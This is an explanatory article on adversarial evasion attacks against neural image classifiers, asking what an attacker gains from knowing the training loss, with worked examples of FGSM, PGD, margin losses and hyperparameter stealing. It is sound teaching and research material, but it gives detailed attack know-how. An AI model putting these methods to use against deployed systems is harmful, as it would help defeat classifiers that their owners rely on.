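# What an attacker gains from knowing a classifier's training loss

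## What does it mean for an attacker to know the training loss?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. In research on attacks it is usually a neural network, written $f_\theta$, where the parameters $\theta$ are the adjustable numbers (weights and biases) that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Given an input $x$, the network computes one real number, called a logit, for each class. A formula called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

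Training is the search for good values of $\theta$. The developer gathers inputs $x_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$ and chooses a training loss $\ell$, a function of the network's prediction and the true label that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Over $N$ examples, training approximately solves

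$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

by gradient descent. Each step starts from the gradient, which records how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, and then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Developers often minimise more than this average. They may add a regulariser, such as a penalty on large parameters, to keep the network from fitting chance patterns in the data. The training objective is the whole function that training minimises, including any regulariser. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of ten years of attacks on machine learning, therefore uses one symbol for the loss and another for the objective. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) makes the same distinction. Two networks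 can have the same training loss but very different objectives.

An evasion attack leaves the trained network alone and changes the input. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Lecture 11*, the notes of an MIT course on deep learning, present it as the training problem with the roles swapped. The attacker holds $\theta$ fixed and looks for a small change $\delta$ to the input that makes the loss large:

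$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Their illustration is a picture of a pig which the network labels an airliner after a change too faint for a person to see.

The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. It caps the size of $\delta$, as measured by a chosen norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm limits the change to each pixel to at most $\epsilon$, while the $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attack several defences with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 of 256 brightness levels.

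*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as a changed input that lies within $\epsilon$ of a natural input and that the classifier gets wrong. It notes that papers differ on whether the classifier must have got the natural input right. This affects the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified. If a classifier already misclassifies a quarter of natural images and those images count, the attack success rate is 25 per cent before the attacker changes anything.

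That definition includes a distance and a wrong answer, but no loss. The attacker maximises a function, the attack loss, only to find wrong answers, and it need not be the function that the developer minimised. Cross-entropy is not even a perfect guide to error. With ten classes, the network can be right when it gives the true class a probability of 0.3 (loss 1.2), yet wrong when it gives the true class 0.45 and another class 0.55 (loss 0.8). An attacker may therefore not need to know the training loss at all, but settling that question requires specifying what else the attacker knows.

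### Where the loss sits in an attacker's knowledge

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) gives an early and explicit answer by ranking five attackers roughly from strongest to weakest. The strongest has the training data, the architecture (the network's layers and how they connect), the weights and the training algorithm, "including the associated loss function". The second has only the architecture and weights. Of the remaining three, one has only a dataset drawn from the same source as the training data, another can submit inputs and see the classifier's answers, and the weakest has input–output pairs but cannot choose the inputs.

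The loss function thus appears by name only at the top of the ranking. The first attacker knows the training data, the training algorithm and the loss, while the second knows none of them, so the ranking cannot show what the loss contributes alone. Papernot and colleagues built their own attack for the second attacker. It uses the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, and does not use the training loss. Against LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits, it produced the wrong digit of the attacker's choosing 97.10 per cent of the time while altering 4.02 per cent of the input features on average. The result shows that an attack can succeed without the loss, though a single undefended digit reader is easy to fool. It leaves open whether an attacker who knew the loss could have succeeded with smaller changes.

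Biggio and Roli replace the ranking with a list of components, any of which an attacker may have or lack:

- the training data;
- the feature set, meaning the properties of the input that the classifier uses;
- the learning algorithm, along with the objective function it minimises;
- the trained parameters, and possibly the hyperparameters (settings such as the strength of the regulariser).

This is more flexible, since it allows for an attacker who has the data but not the parameters, or the reverse. But Biggio and Roli's tuple for the attacker's knowledge still has no separate entry for the objective. Its four symbols stand for data, features, algorithm and parameters, and the objective is included in the algorithm. If an attacker knows what kind of network the target is but not what loss it was trained with, their framework can describe this only by stretching the idea of partly knowing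 an algorithm.

Biggio and Roli also observe that even their "zero-knowledge" attacker knows quite a lot. Someone attacking an image classifier knows that the features are pixels, and someone attacking a network that tells animals apart knows that its developer trained it on pictures of animals. The same reasoning applies to the loss, although Biggio and Roli do not take it that far. Cross-entropy is so common that an attacker who knows only that the target is a neural classifier can guess it and will usually be right. Attackers are therefore rarely completely ignorant of the training loss, and those who are given the formula may learn only what they would have assumed anyway.

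Three labels summarise these combinations. A white-box attacker has the parameters of the target model (the classifier under attack) and can compute anything that follows from them, including gradients. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, such as the training procedure, but not the parameters. A black-box attacker has at most the target's outputs for its queries.

Sources define "white-box" differently. The US standards body NIST (2025) defines it as full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and classes an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the data as grey-box. Carlini and colleagues would call the same attacker white-box, because they define the term as complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. The definitions are least clear about the training loss. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019) describes a white-box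 attacker as knowing the architecture, the weights and "possibly even the training strategy", while *Divided We Fall* (2025) lists architecture, parameters, gradients and training data and does not mention the loss separately. A reader therefore cannot tell from the term "white-box" alone whether the attacker knew how the developer trained the target.

Athalye and colleagues had already complained that researchers use these words in too many senses. They proposed the better practice of listing what the attacker sees in each study: architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, any randomness at test time, and the type of output that queries return. The loss would fall under the training algorithm, which they think any convincing threat model should reveal.

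Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in security, holds that a system should stay safe even when the enemy knows its design, so a defender should not count on a secret method. Carlini and colleagues allow a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. A training loss is hard to replace, because the defender would have to train the network again. Defenders should therefore assume that attackers know the loss. This assumption is a precaution, and it does not establish how much not knowing the loss would hinder an attacker.

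### Formula, procedure and values

"Knowing the training loss" can describe at least three different possessions, and the evidence for one is poor evidence for another.

The least an attacker can know about the training loss is its formula, for example that the developer used cross-entropy rather than squared error. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey that sorts attacks by what the attacker knows, treats this kind of fact as partial training information, separate from the complete training function. The formula takes a prediction as its input, so an attacker can use it only with the target's parameters, the target's outputs or a substitute network.

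Far more informative is the training objective and procedure, which covers the loss formula together with any regularisers, the optimiser, the treatment of the data and whatever defence the developer built into training. The gap between this and the bare formula is easiest to see in adversarial training, a defence in which the developer trains the network on adversarial examples made afresh as training proceeds. Its objective is

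$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The function $\ell$ can be the same cross-entropy as in ordinary training. An attacker who knows only the formula for $\ell$ therefore cannot tell a network trained this way from an undefended one, though the two respond very differently to attack.

An attacker who knows the training procedure, and not just the loss formula, can also use it to train their own network (a surrogate), attack that, and hope that the adversarial examples transfer, meaning that they fool the target as well. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe the training step as estimating the target's parameters by minimising the known objective on substitute data. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls an attacker "translucent-box" if they know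 the architecture, the defence, the training algorithm and the distribution of the data, but not the exact parameters. The paper concedes that a white-box attacker may know less about some things, such as the data distribution, but holds that full details of the model are strictly more powerful for making adversarial examples. If that is right, knowing the procedure should matter most to attackers who cannot get the parameters.

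An attacker may instead know loss values, which means they can submit an input of their choosing and learn the number $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$ for it. Services normally return probabilities, logits or just a label rather than a loss, so the attacker computes the loss from the probabilities or logits. For cross-entropy, this takes only the probability of the true class. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes an early version of this knowledge. Its list of what an attacker may know includes feedback from the classifier on query samples, although that feedback consists of labels. Assion and colleagues separate the cases by what the attacker can observe: class probabilities or logits, a limited number of outputs, the final label only, or nothing. With labels only, the attacker learns whether an attempt succeeded but cannot compute how close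 a failed attempt came.

Loss values and the loss formula come apart in both directions. An attacker who sees probabilities can compute cross-entropy for any input even if the developer trained the network with some other loss, and can use the result as an attack loss without ever learning what the training loss was. An attacker who knows the formula and sees only labels has no values to work with. (The average loss that developers plot during training is no substitute. It is one number for a whole dataset, and an attacker can get no direction from it for changing a particular image.)

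### Measuring what the information adds

The worth of any of these possessions depends on what the attacker already has, so the natural measure is a difference. Let $K$ be the attacker's other knowledge, $I$ the information about the loss, and $S^*$ the success rate of the best attack that the knowledge in brackets permits. The added value of $I$ is

$$V(I \mid K) = S^*(K \text{ and } I) - S^*(K)$$

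with the target, the test inputs, the norm, the budget, the number of queries and the rule for counting successes all the same on both sides.

Two invented examples show why $K$ belongs in the formula. Suppose an attacker with the target's parameters fools it on 940 of 1,000 images and does no better after learning the loss formula, so the added value is zero. Suppose another attacker has suitable data but no parameters. This attacker trains a surrogate with a guessed loss and fools the target on 610 of the images, then trains another with the true loss and fools it on 650, so the added value is four percentage points.

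The word "best" in this definition means that the added value can never be negative, because an attacker can always ignore information. If a better-informed attack does worse in an experiment, it was not the best attack available. Athalye and colleagues use this reasoning to look for signs of gradient masking, in which the gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples exist. Black-box attackers know strictly less than white-box attackers, so a black-box attack that beats a white-box one suggests gradient masking.

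Carlini and colleagues point out that finding the worst allowed change to an input is usually intractable, so researchers approximate it, and any success rate they report is a lower bound on that of the best possible attack. The difference between two such lower bounds can be larger or smaller than the true difference. A study will therefore overstate the benefit of knowing the loss if it compares a carefully designed attack that uses the loss with a careless one that doesn't, and understate it if the attack that uses the loss is the careless one.

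As a partial remedy, Athalye and colleagues suggest running many attacks and scoring each image by whichever attack does best on it. If two attacks each fool the classifier on 60 images out of 100 and overlap on 40, the combined score is 80. This score is appropriate for an attacker who can check attempts against the target, but it overstates the success of one who cannot query the target and must choose a single image without knowing which attempt worked.

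Success rates also can't show the benefit of the information when an attack without it already succeeds on every image. Researchers then have to shrink the budget to see any effect. Carlini and colleagues give another common measure of robustness, the average size of the smallest change that causes an error, which can still show an advantage when both attackers succeed every time.

An attack can use a loss without the attacker knowing the training loss. Nearly every gradient attack uses one, because the attacker needs some function to maximise. A white-box attacker can choose cross-entropy or a margin loss (the best wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit) and compute its gradient from the parameters, whatever loss the developer trained with. Fenaux and Kerschbaum record a standard gradient attack as using knowledge of the loss when it maximises the training loss, and as using none when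 it maximises a margin loss. This is a reasonable description of what went into each attack, but it doesn't measure what the knowledge adds, because an attacker who had only guessed cross-entropy would have run the first attack identically. A fair test has to let the uninformed attacker guess and try several attack losses before attributing any remaining gap to knowledge of the training loss.

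## How is a loss turned into an adversarial example?

The attack reverses the training step. The developer moves $\theta$ downhill on the loss, while the attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and moves $x$ uphill:

$$\text{training: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } x \leftarrow x + \text{a step guided by } \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $L(\theta,x,y)$ stands for $\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$, $\eta$ is the size of the training step, and $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the input. Backpropagation works backwards through a network's layers to compute the gradient with respect to either the input or the parameters. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) interpret the inner maximisation in the adversarial training objective as the attack and the outer minimisation as the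 training.

The training objective may include a penalty on large parameters, but this penalty does not contain $x$, so its gradient with respect to the input is zero. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) includes such a penalty in the logistic, exponential and squared losses it analyses, and the strength of the penalty appears in none of the worst-case perturbations it derives. An attacker who has the parameters therefore does not need to know the penalty.

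### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Suppose the attacker may change each input number by at most $\epsilon$. Write $g = \nabla_x L$ for the gradient at the original input. For a small change $\delta$, the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\, \delta_i$$

The $\ell_\infty$ budget limits each $\delta_i$ separately, so the attacker can maximise each product $g_i\delta_i$ without regard to the others. Where $g_i$ is positive the best choice is $+\epsilon$, and where it is negative the best choice is $-\epsilon$. Together these choices give

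$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

and the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. (Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length $\epsilon$.) Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this step as the fast gradient sign method, and defined $L$ as the cost used to train the network.

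The sign function discards the magnitude of each gradient entry, so multiplying the loss by a thousand doesn't change the step. The loss contributes only one sign for each input number, so two very different losses produce identical attacks whenever their gradients have the same signs.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes can affect the output so much. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the step changes each input by only $\epsilon$ but shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so with weights of average magnitude 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, the shift is about 10.5. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less because its contributions tend to cancel.

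On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The step raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9 per cent and that of a deeper network to 89.4 per cent. The budget is large, but they point out that MNIST digits are almost purely black and white and stay readable under it. These results show that the gradient of the training loss is enough to break an undefended classifier, but not that the attacker needed that particular loss, since the experiments did not compare it with any other.

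### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The linear approximation gets worse as the input moves away from its starting point. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks change from one linear piece to another markedly more often in the fast-gradient-sign direction than in random directions. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. It also gives an attacker a reason to take a short step and then compute the gradient again.

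eCampusOntario's *Methods and Examples*, a chapter of an open textbook, traces the repeated version to Kurakin and colleagues in 2016 and credits Mądry and colleagues with starting it from a random point. Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, is the standard name, although the attacker climbs. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point $x^0$ whose every coordinate lies within $\epsilon$ of the original input $x$.
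2. Compute the gradient of the attack loss at the current point, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)$.
3. Add $\alpha$ times the sign of that gradient, where the step size $\alpha$ is normally smaller than $\epsilon$.
4. Project the result back into the budget: if a coordinate has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original value, reset it to the nearest allowed value. For images, also keep each pixel within its valid range.
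5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from other random points, and keep a result that the classifier gets wrong or, failing that, the one with the highest loss.

For other norms, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) replaces the sign in step 3 with the unit-length direction that raises the loss fastest.

Mądry and colleagues' results show how much the search procedure matters when the loss stays fixed. They attacked an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255. The network classified 87.3 per cent of the unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1 per cent under the single-step attack, 50.0 per cent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent under twenty. All three attacks used cross-entropy, so the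 10.3-point gap between the first and the last comes from the search alone. On their MNIST network, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 93.2 per cent after one run of 40 steps and 90.4 per cent when the attacker could pick the best of 20 runs. Search differences that produce gaps of this size have to be ruled out before a stronger attack can be credited to a better-chosen loss.

Beyond some point, more searching raises the loss very little. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, even though the end points lay far apart. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients of the loss will find much higher values, though they allow that isolated higher peaks may exist. The conjecture covers only how high an attacker can push a given loss, not whether a high value of that loss means a wrong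 answer.

In practice, a higher loss does not necessarily mean more misclassifications. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recorded cross-entropy over 20 steps of PGD and found that it rose and then leveled off on every model. The mean final losses of two adversarially trained models differed by only 0.052, and the paper concludes that mean loss is an unreliable guide to which model is more robust. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) observes that cross-entropy is highest when the network predicts a wrong label with the greatest possible confidence, but an attacker usually needs only a wrong label.

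### A worked example

Suppose a classifier with two inputs computes the score $s = w \cdot x$, where $w = (2, -1)$, and answers $+1$ when the score is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. The input $x = (1, 0.5)$ has true label $+1$ and a score of $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, so the classifier classifies it correctly. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.6.

Take the logistic loss first, which is cross-entropy for two classes. For the label $+1$ it equals $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, here about 0.20. Its slope with respect to the score is $-1/(1+e^{1.5})$, or about $-0.182$, and the gradient with respect to the input is that slope times $w$:

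$$\nabla_x L \approx -0.182 \times (2, -1) \approx (-0.365,\ 0.182)$$

The signs are minus and plus, so the attacker lowers the first coordinate by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.6, which gives $x' = (0.4, 1.1)$. The new score is $0.8 - 1.1 = -0.3$, so the classifier outputs $-1$ and the attack succeeds.

Now suppose the developer trained the same classifier with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-s)$, the usual loss for support vector machines. This loss is zero for any score above 1, so at a score of 1.5 its gradient is also zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. The squared loss, $(1-s)^2$, is worse for the attacker. It penalises any departure from 1, including a score that is too confidently correct, so at 1.5 it increases with the score. Its gradient there is $(2,-1)$, and an attacker who follows it moves the input away from the decision boundary.

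| Attack loss | Gradient at $x$ | New input | New score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $(-0.365,\ 0.182)$ | $(0.4,\ 1.1)$ | $-0.3$ | misclassified |
| Hinge | $(0,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 0.5)$ | $1.5$ | unchanged |
| Squared | $(2,\ -1)$ | $(1.6,\ -0.1)$ | $3.3$ | more firmly correct |

Every row uses the same parameters, input and budget. If the classifier had been trained with the hinge or the squared loss, an attacker who used that loss would fail, but one who used the logistic loss would succeed.

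The two failures have different causes. The hinge loss reaches its maximum over the allowed inputs, 1.3, at the adversarial example $(0.4, 1.1)$, but it is flat at the starting point, so the gradient there gives the attacker no direction. Random restarts fix this. About 29 per cent of the points within the budget have a score below 1, where the hinge loss slopes the right way, so ten random starts will include at least one such point about 97 per cent of the time. The squared loss reaches its maximum at $(1.6, -0.1)$, an input that the classifier gets right. It equals 5.29 there and 1.69 at the adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues make the same distinction between losses that are hard to optimise and losses that are not "consistent", meaning that even a perfect optimiser may return an input that the classifier gets right.

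Restarts can still help an attacker who uses the squared loss, provided the attacker checks the predicted label at the end of each run. A run of small steps that begins where the score is below 1 lowers the score to $-0.3$ and fools the classifier. An attacker who keeps only the run with the highest loss will discard this one for a run that reaches a loss of 5.29 but doesn't fool the classifier.

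### Why the choice of loss often makes no difference with two classes

The example generalises to any linear classifier with two classes. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$ be the signed score, which is positive exactly when the classifier is right. Logistic, hinge and squared loss are all functions $\ell(m)$ of this one number. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x\, \ell(m) = \ell'(m)\, y\, w$$

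The loss affects the gradient only through $\ell'(m)$, a single number that multiplies every coordinate. If $\ell'(m)$ is negative, the signed step is $-\epsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$, however large or small $\ell'(m)$ is. Every loss that is strictly decreasing at the point therefore yields the same adversarial example. If $\ell'(m)$ is zero, the step is zero, and if it is positive, every coordinate moves in the wrong direction.

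The agreement does not depend on the linear approximation of the loss. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, solve the full maximisation for convex decreasing losses. The attacker raises any such loss most by making the signed score as low as possible, and under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the lowest reachable value is

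$$m - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Their list includes the hinge loss. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) also finds the same shift for hinge loss and cross-entropy when it perturbs the input to a network's final linear layer. Solving the maximisation exactly therefore works even on the flat stretch that stops a gradient step. The result does not cover the squared loss, because that loss is not decreasing everywhere. For the squared loss, *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* derives a worst-case step that reverses direction depending on whether the score is above or below the label, as in the worked example.

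In the example, the largest possible reduction is $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$, which takes the score from 1.5 to $-0.3$. With a budget below 0.5, the attacker could not bring the score down to zero, even knowing the loss. When the attacker already has $w$ and $b$, learning the training loss adds nothing, because the best attack needs only the signs of the weights and the true label. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and this attack raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent at a budget of 0.25.

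Much of this also holds for a deep network with two classes. The signed score $m$ is then the true-class logit minus the other logit, a curved function of $x$, and the gradient of the loss is $\ell'(m)\,\nabla_x m$. At every point, each component of this gradient still has the same sign under any decreasing loss, so PGD follows the same path under all of them from the same start. The paths can differ only if a loss's slope becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

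### Why several classes break the agreement

With three or more classes, no single score remains for every loss to push down. Write $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ for its probability. Differentiating cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, gives

$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{CE}} = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \big(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Each term in brackets is the direction in which wrong class $k$ gains fastest on the true class. Cross-entropy adds up these directions, weighting each by the probability that the network currently gives to the class. A margin loss uses just one of them:

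$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{margin}} = \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y, \qquad j = \text{the wrong class with the highest logit}$$

With two classes, the sum has a single term, and the two gradients differ only by the positive factor $p_k$. With more classes, the gradients can point in different directions. Goodfellow and colleagues note that an attacker usually cannot find one perturbation that lines up with the weight vectors of all the classes.

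A second small example shows how this can cost the attacker a success. Let a linear classifier have true class A and rivals B and C. B's logit is 1.0 below A's, and C's is 1.2 below. Let B gain on A along $(2, 1)$ and C along $(-1, -3)$, and set the budget at 0.4. The probabilities of B and C are about 0.22 and 0.18, so the cross-entropy gradient is

$$0.22 \times (2, 1) + 0.18 \times (-1, -3) \approx (0.26,\ -0.32)$$

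The signed step for cross-entropy is $(+0.4, -0.4)$. It leaves B 0.6 behind A and C 0.4 behind, so the classifier is still right. The margin loss counts only B as a rival, and its step, $(+0.4, +0.4)$, puts B ahead by 0.2. The cross-entropy step fails because it is a compromise between moving toward B and moving toward C, either of which the attacker could have reached directly. Taking smaller steps from the same start does not help, because the cross-entropy gradient keeps the same signs all the way to $(+0.4, -0.4)$.

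A random restart could still succeed here, since cross-entropy is greatest at the corner where C has the highest score. But *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a classifier for which the exact maximiser of cross-entropy within the budget is classified correctly, even though maximising the margin over the same set finds an adversarial example. This can happen because, with more than two classes, a correct prediction can have a higher cross-entropy than a wrong one.

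A margin loss avoids this defect because it is positive exactly when the classifier errs. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) therefore defines the optimal attack as the one that maximises the amount by which a wrong class's score exceeds the true class's score. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) uses a margin loss instead of cross-entropy in its PGD attack because the margin loss concentrates on the two most likely classes.

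Targeting the runner-up can still fail. In the example with A, B and C, B starts closer to A, but C gains faster, so an attacker needs a budget of 0.33 to make B win and only 0.30 to make C win. At a budget of 0.32, a single step on the margin loss targets B and fails, while a step targeting C succeeds. The attacker can instead try each wrong class in turn. For a linear classifier, this is guaranteed to find an adversarial example if one exists within the budget. The attacker needs the parameters and one step per wrong class, but doesn't need to know the training loss.

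## What does the loss add to parameters and data?

Take an attacker who holds the target's parameters $\theta$ and an image $x$ with its true label $y$. The adversarial examples for that image form the set

$$A = \{x' : \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ \arg\max_k z_k(x') \neq y\}$$

where $z_k(x')$ is the logit that the network gives to class $k$. Neither the training loss nor the training data appears in this expression. Both shaped $\theta$ during training, but once $\theta$ is fixed they have no further influence on the network's outputs. The attacker can compute every logit for any input, and therefore any function of the logits, including whatever loss the developer minimised. Learning the formula adds nothing to $A$. A digital image has finitely many brightness levels, so an attacker with unlimited computing time could simply check every allowed image, and the added value of the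 formula would be exactly zero.

Real attackers have limited time, and knowing the formula might help them choose which loss to try first. Suppose an attacker can think of five plausible losses, including the training loss. Running PGD with all five takes five times as long as running it with one. The attacker can check each result on their own copy of the network and keep any that it misclassifies, so the five runs together succeed on every image that the training loss alone would have broken. Knowing the formula therefore saves at most four-fifths of the computing time, unless the developer used a loss too unusual for the attacker to think of. It saves that much only if the training loss is also a good attack loss, which it often isn't.

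### Recovering part of the objective

An attacker with both the parameters and the training data can also work out a part of the objective that the developer kept secret. *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018) shows how to recover $\lambda$, the weight on the regulariser.

Write the objective as $L(w) + \lambda R(w)$, where $w$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss over the training data and $R$ for the regulariser. Training ends near a minimum of this function, and at a minimum the gradient is zero:

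$$b + \lambda a = 0, \qquad b = \nabla_w L(w), \quad a = \nabla_w R(w)$$

The attacker can compute $b$ from the data and the parameters, and $a$ from the parameters alone. This gives one equation per parameter, but only one unknown. Since training never lands exactly on the minimum, the equations disagree slightly, and the attacker takes the least-squares solution:

$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{a^\top b}{a^\top a}$$

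Suppose $w = (2, -1)$ and the penalty is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so $a = (4, -2)$. If the gradient of the loss over the training data is $b = (-0.41,\ 0.19)$, the first equation gives $\lambda = 0.1025$ and the second gives $\lambda = 0.095$. The least-squares estimate is $2.02/20 = 0.101$.

The method assumes that the attacker knows the training set, the parameters and the form of the loss and regulariser. Wang and Gong prove that the estimate is exact when the parameters are an exact minimum, and that for small deviations the error grows in proportion to the deviation. They tested it on six datasets with values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 1,000, and for regression models the relative error stayed below $10^{-4}$. The neural networks they tested had three layers. Developers of large image classifiers often stop training early or train on randomly altered copies of the images, so the gradient at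 the final parameters may be far from zero. The small-network results are therefore weak evidence about such classifiers.

An attacker who is unsure of the loss could use the surplus equations to test candidate formulas. The right formula leaves $b + \hat\lambda a$ close to zero in every coordinate, and a wrong one usually doesn't. The attacker may therefore be able to partly recover the form of the loss, at least for simple models that the developer trained to convergence.

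The choice of loss also affects how easily a developer can prevent the recovery. Wang and Gong tried rounding the parameters before release. On one dataset, rounding to one decimal place multiplied the estimation error by about $10^5$ for a classifier trained with cross-entropy and about $10^6$ with squared hinge loss, but only about $10^2$ with ordinary hinge loss.

The recovered $\lambda$ helps very little in making adversarial examples, since an attacker who holds the parameters can ignore the penalty. Knowing $\lambda$ could help someone train a surrogate, but anyone able to recover it already has the target. This is also true of attackers who start without the parameters, because Wang and Gong's method for that case begins by stealing them through queries. Their own aim was to save money on training. On Amazon's machine-learning service, they trained a model on 3 per cent of a dataset,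 stole its parameters with 200 queries, recovered $\lambda$, and retrained on all the data with that value. This cost \$0.16, against \$1.02 for letting the service choose $\lambda$ on the full dataset, and the accuracies of the two resulting models were within 1 per cent of each other.

### Why the training loss can leave an attacker without a gradient

With two classes, let $m$ be the true-class logit minus the other logit. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the input is the gradient of the logit gap multiplied by

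$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

in size, which is the probability of the wrong class. At a gap of 10 this factor is about $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$. That is small but harmless to PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which uses only the signs. At a gap of 200 the factor is about $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can represent is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. For a margin loss the factor is 1 at both gaps.

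The attacker's gradient can become inaccurate at gaps well below 200. Software usually computes the true class's share of the gradient as $p_y - 1$, and in single precision $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the gap passes about 17. That share is then zero, so the gradient still includes the term that raises the wrong logit but not the one that lowers the true logit.

A large gap between logits does not mean the classifier is hard to fool. Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by 20 turns a gap of 10 into a gap of 200. This changes neither the predictions nor the set of adversarial examples, but an attacker who maximises cross-entropy now gets a gradient of zero. An attacker who looks at the logits can see the problem and fix it by dividing them by 20 before computing cross-entropy, or by switching to a margin loss. Neither fix requires any information about the training.

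*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) calls this failure the "zero loss" phenomenon. It recommends attack losses that use the logits directly, because logits vary roughly linearly while the loss can vary exponentially. A logit-based attack fooled two small CIFAR-10 networks every time, one trained with a penalty on large weights and one without. But the attack had no fixed budget, so a 100 per cent success rate is not hard to achieve.

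### Carlini and Wagner's seven attack losses

The best-known comparison of attack losses comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They assume complete access to the network. Their attack aims at a particular wrong class $t$ and, instead of working within a fixed budget, looks for the smallest change that produces it. The attacker minimises

$$D(x, x+\delta) + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

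where $D$ measures the size of the change, $f$ is the attack loss, and $c$ sets the balance between them. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of $f$ on 1,000 random instances. For each they ran 20 rounds of binary search for a good $c$, with 10,000 gradient steps per round. These are the results on MNIST for a randomly chosen target class, using the method of keeping pixels in range that they later adopted for their main attack:

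| Attack loss | Uses | Success rate | Mean $\ell_2$ change when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | probabilities | 100% | 4.35 |
| Margin, cut off at zero | probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
| Smoothed margin | probabilities | 44% | 3.47 |
| Target's shortfall below 0.5 | probabilities | 55% | 4.03 |
| Logarithm of target's probability | probabilities | 100% | 3.58 |
| Margin, cut off at zero | logits | 100% | 3.47 |
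| Smoothed margin | logits | 100% | 3.53 |

Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer of the seven, but this is hard to reconcile with the success rates. Cross-entropy never failed, while three of the others failed about half the time. The small changes in those three rows cover only the images on which the attack worked, presumably the easier ones. Cross-entropy did need a change about 25 per cent larger than the logit margin needed. If the attacker can change the image only slightly, that difference could decide whether an attack succeeds.

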